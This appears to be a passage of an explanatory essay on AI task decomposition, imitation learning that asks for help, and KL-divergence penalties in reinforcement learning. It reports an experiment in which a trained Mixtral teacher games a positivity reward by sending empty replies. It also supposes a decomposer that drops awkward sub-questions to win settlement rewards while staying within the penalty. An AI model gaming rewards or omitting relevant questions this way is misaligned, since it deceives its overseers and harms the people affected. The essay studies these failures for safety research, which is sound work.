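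It also takes up the person's time, and how much depends on how often unfamiliar choices come up further down. Suppose every question has five sub-questions, and each sub-question of an unfamiliar question has some chance of needing an unfamiliar split of its own. If each unfamiliar split leads on average to *r* more, and *r* is less than 1, the expected total is

1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1 / (1 − *r*).

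If each part has a 10 per cent chance of needing an unfamiliar choice, *r* is 0.5 and the expected total is 2. The person then faces an average of one more such choice after the first, and in 59 per cent of problems faces no more. At 20 per cent, *r* is 1, and there is an average of one unfamiliar choice at every level, however deep the tree goes. At 30 per cent, a tree with ten levels of splits contains about 113 on average. A modest increase in the chance that a part is unfamiliar can therefore turn a small job into an impossible one. The person may also have to reopen the first split, as Byrnes's engineers do when a problem with the laser turns out to need a different algorithm.

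Even if a person decides to treat the rains as an insurance problem, the system still has to work out who gains from the cooling. It could count gains in money or in people spared dangerous heat. In the earlier figures, the spraying state received half of the gains, so it owed 0.4 billion dollars a year. If that half was measured in money, and only a fifth of the people spared live in that state, counting people instead would reduce its bill to 0.16 billion. This lower-level choice therefore matters a great deal, and it is also unprecedented.

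### The system asks when its models disagree

A person needn't look through the whole tree if the system can recognise unfamiliar choices and ask about them. The imitator that Cohen and colleagues designed in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* does this by comparing many candidate models of the demonstrator. Each model has a weight, which depends on how plausible it was at the start and how well it has predicted the demonstrator's choices since. The imitator ranks the models by weight and keeps a model if

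its weight ≥ α × (its own weight + the weights of all models ranked above it),

where α is a small number that the developers set. A smaller α keeps more models and makes the imitator more cautious.

In this invented example, the system has to choose how to open the case of the rains, and α is 0.05:

| Model of the demonstrator | Weight | Asks about fault first | Asks who gains first |
|---|---|---|---|
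| A | 0.60 | 80% | 20% |
| B | 0.30 | 30% | 70% |
| C | 0.08 | 50% | 50% |
| D | 0.02 | 5% | 95% |

The imitator keeps A, B and C and drops D, because 0.02 is less than 0.05 × 1. For each opening, it uses the lowest probability that any remaining model gives, which is 30 per cent for fault and 20 per cent for gains. It asks the demonstrator the other 50 per cent of the time. In an ordinary factory accident, all the models it keeps might give at least 95 per cent to the same opening, so it would ask at most 5 per cent of the time.

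So the imitator doesn't always ask about the rains. But as long as it has kept the true model of the demonstrator, it never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. A client leaves if the recommendations clearly stop matching her tastes. The imitator started with about half a million models of the agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 time steps each, it asked the agent an average of 487 times per run, or for about 4 per cent of the clients' requests. No client left in any of the runs.

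Their theorems guarantee much less than this. One limits the sum, over all time, of the cubed probability that the imitator asks a question. The imitator may ask infinitely often, but its questions must become rarer. With the travel agency's figures and equal starting weights, the limit is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, although the sum over 32,768 steps cannot exceed 32,768. The main theorem, on keeping unlikely events unlikely, is also weak in practice. For very rare events, squaring the odds against the event only divides the limit by about eight.

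The guarantees also depend on three assumptions. The candidate models must include the true model of the demonstrator, which Cohen and colleagues concede is unrealistic in many settings. The developers must set α well below that model's starting weight, which they can only estimate. Finally, how the world and the demonstrator respond to an action must not depend on whether the demonstrator or the imitator took it.

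Even if all three hold, the theorems compare the imitator with the demonstrator, not with the right answer. If the lawyer it asks about the rains would start with fault out of habit, an imitator that starts with fault has imitated the lawyer perfectly. Asking keeps the imitator acting like people and lets them know that the choice is unfamiliar, but someone who can make the choice still has to be available.

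Another way to recognise an unfamiliar choice is to measure how far it is from past ones. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, studied a system that asks a mentor when its situation is unlike any it has met. They prove that both its number of questions and its total shortfall compared with the mentor grow more slowly than the number of steps, even if some mistakes are permanent. When situations vary in *n* dimensions, the limit on the shortfall after *T* steps grows as

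*T*^((2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2)).

Ignoring constants, the result allows about 32,000 requests for help over a million steps in one dimension and 530,000 in ten, so we can conclude little from it about complicated situations. The developers must also supply the measure of distance. With the wrong measure, a system could have copied Pacioli's rule without asking anybody.

If no mentor is available, the system can decline to act. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, proves that if every case is far from past experience, a system has no safe way to find out where acting would help. His model assumes that declining is harmless, but declining to settle the dispute over the rains would leave the neighbour to bear the whole loss, as it does under liability.

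### Trying several splits and comparing the answers

The system can also try several approaches, as the worker with the bathtub did. Every split still comes from an imitator, and nobody has to reward anything. However, this takes extra work and requires some way to compare answers that may take different forms, such as a single payment and a yearly premium.

Disagreement between splits is often more informative than agreement, because it can reveal that at least one split is invalid. Agreement shows that the answer doesn't depend on which of those splits the system uses, but the answer could still be wrong if the splits tend to fail in the same way.

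Suppose two ways of splitting a problem each give the right answer 60 per cent of the time, their errors are independent, and their wrong answers are spread evenly over ten possibilities. They agree on the right answer 36 per cent of the time and on a wrong one 1.6 per cent of the time, so an answer they agree on is right about 96 per cent of the time.

Now suppose that in 20 per cent of problems, every split the system produces leaves out the same question and gives the same wrong answer. In the other problems, each split is right three times in four, independently of the others. A single split is still right 60 per cent of the time, but an answer that two splits agree on is right only 69 per cent of the time. If ten splits all agree, their answer is right only 18 per cent of the time, because a shared omission always makes all ten agree and ten independent splits are rarely all right.

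An imitator is prone to leave the same things out of each split because it draws all its splits from the habits of the same people. The mechanics who didn't notice that branches were missing from a fault tree would probably have overlooked the same gaps in a second tree. Splits from different professions should have fewer omissions in common, but lawyers and actuaries may both take for granted whatever their clients usually tell them.

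In the case of the rains, comparing liability, insurance and the common fund doesn't settle who should pay. All three are based on a loss of 10 billion dollars. If the neighbour could have saved 2 billion by planting a hardier crop, that figure is wrong, and the agreement among the three is not evidence that it is right.

### Rewarding results and penalising divergence

If someone can score the results, the system could keep the split that scores best. Picking the best of 100 splits from an imitator makes any given split at most 100 times as likely as before. Reinforcement learning can change the probabilities much more, because it keeps raising the probability of whatever earned a reward. The system may find better splits than people do, but Cohen and Hutter's argument for the safety of imitation no longer applies directly, since the system is no longer trained only to imitate people.

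The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the imitator that the training started from. It uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL. If the trained decomposer chooses the possible splits with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … and the imitator chooses them with probabilities *q*₁, *q*₂, …, the divergence is

*p*₁ ln(*p*₁/*q*₁) + *p*₂ ln(*p*₂/*q*₂) + …,

measured in units called nats. Training then maximises

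expected reward − β × divergence,

where β is the strength of the penalty. Always choosing one particular split costs 0.7 nats if the imitator would choose it half the time, and 6.9 nats if the imitator would choose it one time in 1,000. If the imitator would never choose it, the cost is infinite. So the decomposer can favour good splits that people seldom use, but can't use any that the imitator has ruled out completely. Zenkner and colleagues used a different kind of anchor, an imitation term in the training, and without it their decomposer failed on most new tasks.

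Developers differ in how tightly they apply the penalty. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the first project to train language models on human ratings in this way set a target divergence and adjusted β by up to 2 per cent at each update to stay near it. The lecture also shows a run with β at zero and describes the resulting curve as healthy.

### Why the penalty can be weak in new situations

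Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to an imitator may not keep a system close to the people it imitates. For example, lawyers might never split up a case to hide evidence, while an uncertain imitator gives such a split a probability of 1 per cent. A decomposer that splits cases this way 1 per cent of the time would then have zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the lawyers.

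An open-minded imitator cannot avoid leaving such probabilities. For every model of how lawyers behave, there is another that makes the same predictions until some new event happens, and from then on predicts that lawyers will do whatever earns the most reward. No record from before the event can tell these models apart. The imitator in the proof gives more weight to models with shorter programs, so the second model has less weight. But it is lighter by a factor of 2^Δ at most, where

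Δ = *K*(reward) + *K*(event) + *K*(target) + a constant.

Here *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes something, and the target combines how much reward to aim for with the probability the imitator assigns to the history so far. A decomposer that waits for the event and then comes close to the maximum reward therefore diverges from the imitator by at most Δ bits in total over all its later choices.

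If the event is simple, Δ can be small. For example, "a state has cooled the planet" is a fairly simple event, and no record of lawyers' work shows what they do after it. More demonstrations don't help much. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They point out that self-driving cars still encounter unprecedented road conditions, even after training on enormous datasets.

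The result holds for an ideal reasoner that no computer could run, so the researchers also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. One copy played a student and another played a teacher, which they trained with rewards. The teacher received a reward between 0 and 1 for each of the student's replies, depending on how positive an automatic rater scored it. The researchers limited the teacher's total divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats over a whole 256-token conversation.

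With 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty replies. The student then did the same, and an empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. Starting the silence used much of the allowance, but once both sides were silent, the original model also predicted more silence, so continuing used very little. The teacher switched from double to single spacing to fit in more empty replies. With 10 nats, it was silent less consistently. In paired comparisons, GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's conversations to those with the 20-nat teacher 89 per cent of the time, and to those with the 10-nat teacher 85 per cent.

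With an allowance of 10 nats, a trained model can always do something that the imitator would do in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep responding with silence to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the trained teacher differed more from real teachers than from the imitator. Longer conversations with the same total allowance didn't make the silence less frequent.

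A decomposer can exploit the penalty in the same way. It is penalized once for a strange first split, and every later step may then be just what the imitator would do with those sub-questions. If developers rewarded the decomposer whenever both states signed a settlement over the rains, it might learn to leave out any question that could delay the signing, such as whether farmers in the poorest region lost more than the average. If the imitator would choose that split with probability 1 in 1,000, the decomposer could use it every time and stay within either allowance.

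The experiment supports only part of the argument. Silence is simple regardless of how much reward it earns, so the claim that strategies with nearly maximal reward tend to be simple remains untested. Cohen and colleagues also say that the experiment's result was bad but not catastrophic, and that current systems were too weak to show the full failure.

### Stronger anchors and other replies

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to measure divergence from the cautious imitator that asks for help. If its assumptions hold, that imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does, so a decomposer that stays within 10 nats of it also stays within 10 nats of the demonstrator. The cautious imitator may rule out every available split, in which case the system has to ask for help. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator. Cohen and colleagues suggest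 that a group of separately trained models might be a start, but where a catastrophe is possible, they would not rely on one without a strong argument that the models don't all omit the same relevant possibility.

In an online discussion of the paper, also titled *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. Another thought that rewards can extend further than behaviour, since a person can recognise a cure for malaria without being able to imagine the steps that led to it. That is a good argument for training on results when people can recognise good ones, but it helps little with the rains.

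People also disagree about what the penalty keeps normal. *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* suggests that the trend towards small, controlled updates makes bizarre solutions less likely unless similar ones have already succeeded. A reader replied that the penalty mostly works from sentence to sentence, so a model could still write beautiful paragraphs whose natural conclusion is to cheat. A commenter on the paper by Cohen and colleagues proposed penalising strangeness in a summary of the output as well as in the output's individual words, but said the idea needed testing. For a decomposer, the proposal would mean checking whether the whole list of sub-questions looks normal.

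*ARMOR* (2026) reports another weakness from later experiments, in which the usual penalty was not enough to keep training both stable and improving. The penalty discourages outputs that the reference model would seldom produce, but it doesn't discourage a model from abandoning good outputs that the reference model would produce. If an imitator used liability for half of all disputes like the one over the rains, insurance for 30 per cent and a common fund for 20 per cent, a decomposer that always used liability would incur a penalty of only 0.7 nats, even though it would have lost the alternatives that the system needs for comparing answers.

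*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) replaces the penalty with an aversion to novelty. The system's actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its model of the world allows for a reward as low as −*L*. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore has little to gain from a new strategy and a lot to lose. It hands control to a trusted mentor whenever its expected reward, suitably averaged over time, falls to −1 or lower. If *L* is 100 and the only possible rewards are 1 or −100 for ever, it hands over once the chance of −100 reaches about 2 per cent.

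The system also lets its mentors take over at random, less and less often, so that it can learn from them. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that it eventually does about as well as the best mentor at almost every step, and that no sufficiently simple event happens for the first time under the system's own control. The proof doesn't rule out harms that take a long description, and the ideal version of the system cannot be computed. But a mentor only needs to know a safe action and doesn't have to recognise every dangerous one.

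The system spends nearly all its time maximising reward, so the original argument for imitation applies less than it does with a penalty. But the system doesn't need a record of how people would handle a new situation, as long as a mentor is there when it arises. In the rains example, the mentor would have to make the first split.
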